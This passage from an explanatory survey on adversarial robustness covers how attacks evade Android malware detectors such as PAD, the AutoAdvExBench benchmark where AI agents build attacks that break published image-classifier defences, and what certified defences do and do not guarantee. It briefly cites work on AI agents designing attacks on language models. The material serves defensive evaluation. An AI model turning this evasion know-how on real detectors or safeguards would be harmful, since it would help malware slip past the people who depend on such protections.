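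One detector was an ordinary neural network with no defence. Two used adversarial training, either with one type of attack (AT-rFGSM) or with a mixture (AT-MaxMA). Four added a second model to detect tampering (KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN). The last, PAD, added a second model and adversarially trained both models on a mixture of attacks.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi designed an attack for yes-or-no features that tries to change as few of them as possible. The table shows how often it evaded each detector. In the first column of results, the attacker knew the classifier but not the second model, and could change any number of features. In the next three, the attacker knew everything. The final column gives the share of harmless apps that the detector wrongly flagged when there was no attack. Apps that the second model marked as suspicious count as flagged.

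| Detector | Second model unknown | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 3.1% |
| AT-rFGSM | – | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| AT-MaxMA | – | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 9.6% |
| KDE | 91.8% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% | 5.5% |
| DLA | 94.2% | 91.2% | 100% | 100% | 4.3% |
| DNN+ | 61.4% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 6.2% |
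| ICNN | 97.9% | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 10.6% |
| PAD | 3.3% | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 10.4% |

Attacks evaded PAD only 3.3% of the time when the attacker did not know about its second model. In that test, the attack fooled PAD's classifier every time, so the second model provided all the protection. When the attacker accounted for both models, the evasion rate rose to 94.6%.

An earlier evaluation of PAD found evasion rates below 16.6% for fifteen gradient-based attacks with no limit on the number of changes. The new attack's greater strength explains only part of the difference. Mimicry, an older attack that uses no gradients and makes malware resemble harmless apps, evaded PAD 67.2% of the time in the new tests. PGD with a Euclidean measure of the size of changes reached 79.9%, partly because Jafari and Shameli-Sendi improved the way it converts fractional changes into yes-or-no ones. They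 also ran each gradient-based attack for 10,000 steps and tuned it to each detector, while earlier studies often used few steps and the same settings for every defence.

Adversarial training clearly helped when the attacker could change few features. The median successful attack changed 30 features against AT-MaxMA and 4 against the ordinary network. Adding a second model without adversarial training gave almost no extra protection, since the median stayed at 4 for all four detectors built this way. PAD was easier to evade than AT-MaxMA when the attacker could change up to 10 or 50 features, and only slightly harder when there was no limit.

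How much these numbers matter depends on how hard the changes are to make in a real app. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi changed lists of features and did not build working apps, so some of their evasions may be impossible in practice. But the attack on Sec-SVM changed an average of more than 50 features per real app with little effort, so the results for 50 changes may be more informative than those for 10.

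False positives make the more robust detectors hard to use. PAD and AT-MaxMA wrongly flagged about one harmless app in ten. An app store that receives 100,000 harmless apps would have to review about 10,000 of them, compared with about 3,000 with the ordinary network.

### Automated testing

Experts need time to develop adaptive attacks, which is one reason weak defences can go unchallenged for years. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well AI agents can develop them. An agent receives the paper and code for a defence and has to produce altered images that fool the defence.

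To build the test, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 suitable defences with public code. After a few hours of work on each, they could run the code from only 46 of those papers. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. They stress that this does not make the other papers wrong. But it does mean that outsiders cannot easily check most published defences, with or without an AI agent's help.

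The 46 papers provided 51 versions of real defences. Carlini and colleagues added 24 simplified defences from a course that teaches researchers how to test robustness. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best agent defeated 21% of the real defences. The final 2025 version reports 37% for several agents combined and 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 alone. The combined agents defeated 87% of the simplified defences, so much of the difficulty with the real ones came from working with untidy research code.

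A defence may be insecure even if an agent fails to break it. When an agent succeeds, the original paper's claims may still hold, because the tested version may be simplified or poorly tuned. The agents also used models from 2025, so current ones would probably do much better than 37%. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have since designed attacks on language models that outperform more than thirty existing methods, and argues that every new defence should be tested against this kind of automated search.

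Simpler tools can catch some problems before anyone designs an attack. *Auto-ART*, for example, screens a model for signs of masked gradients, including a large gap between the results of attacks that use the model's internals and attacks that do not. A defender could run this check routinely, but a model that passes would still need an adaptive test.

### What a certificate settles

A certificate proves a limit on the error that any attack within a given perturbation budget can cause, including adaptive attacks and attacks that nobody has invented yet. Masked gradients cannot affect this limit. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes an early example for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The certificate proved that no attack changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could cause more than 35% test error.

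Using a certificate and an attack together gives both a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy. If a certificate covers 50% of test inputs and the best known attack leaves 60% correctly classified, true robust accuracy is between 50% and 60%, so a better attack can lower the result by at most 10 points. For an adversarially trained network without a certificate, it is not known how much a better attack could lower the result.

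The proof applies only to the changes it describes, and attackers can choose others. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), certified radii from randomized smoothing are typically smaller than changes that people cannot see. In *Breaking Certified Defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploited this limit by making changes that were larger than the certified radius but hard for people to notice. The classifiers gave the altered images wrong labels and issued certificates for those labels, even though the proofs were still correct.

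Proofs for defences that rely on hard-to-change features are limited in the same way. The guarantee for a monotonic malware detector, for example, covers only attacks that add content. Defenders still need adaptive attacks to test how either kind of defence performs outside its guarantee.
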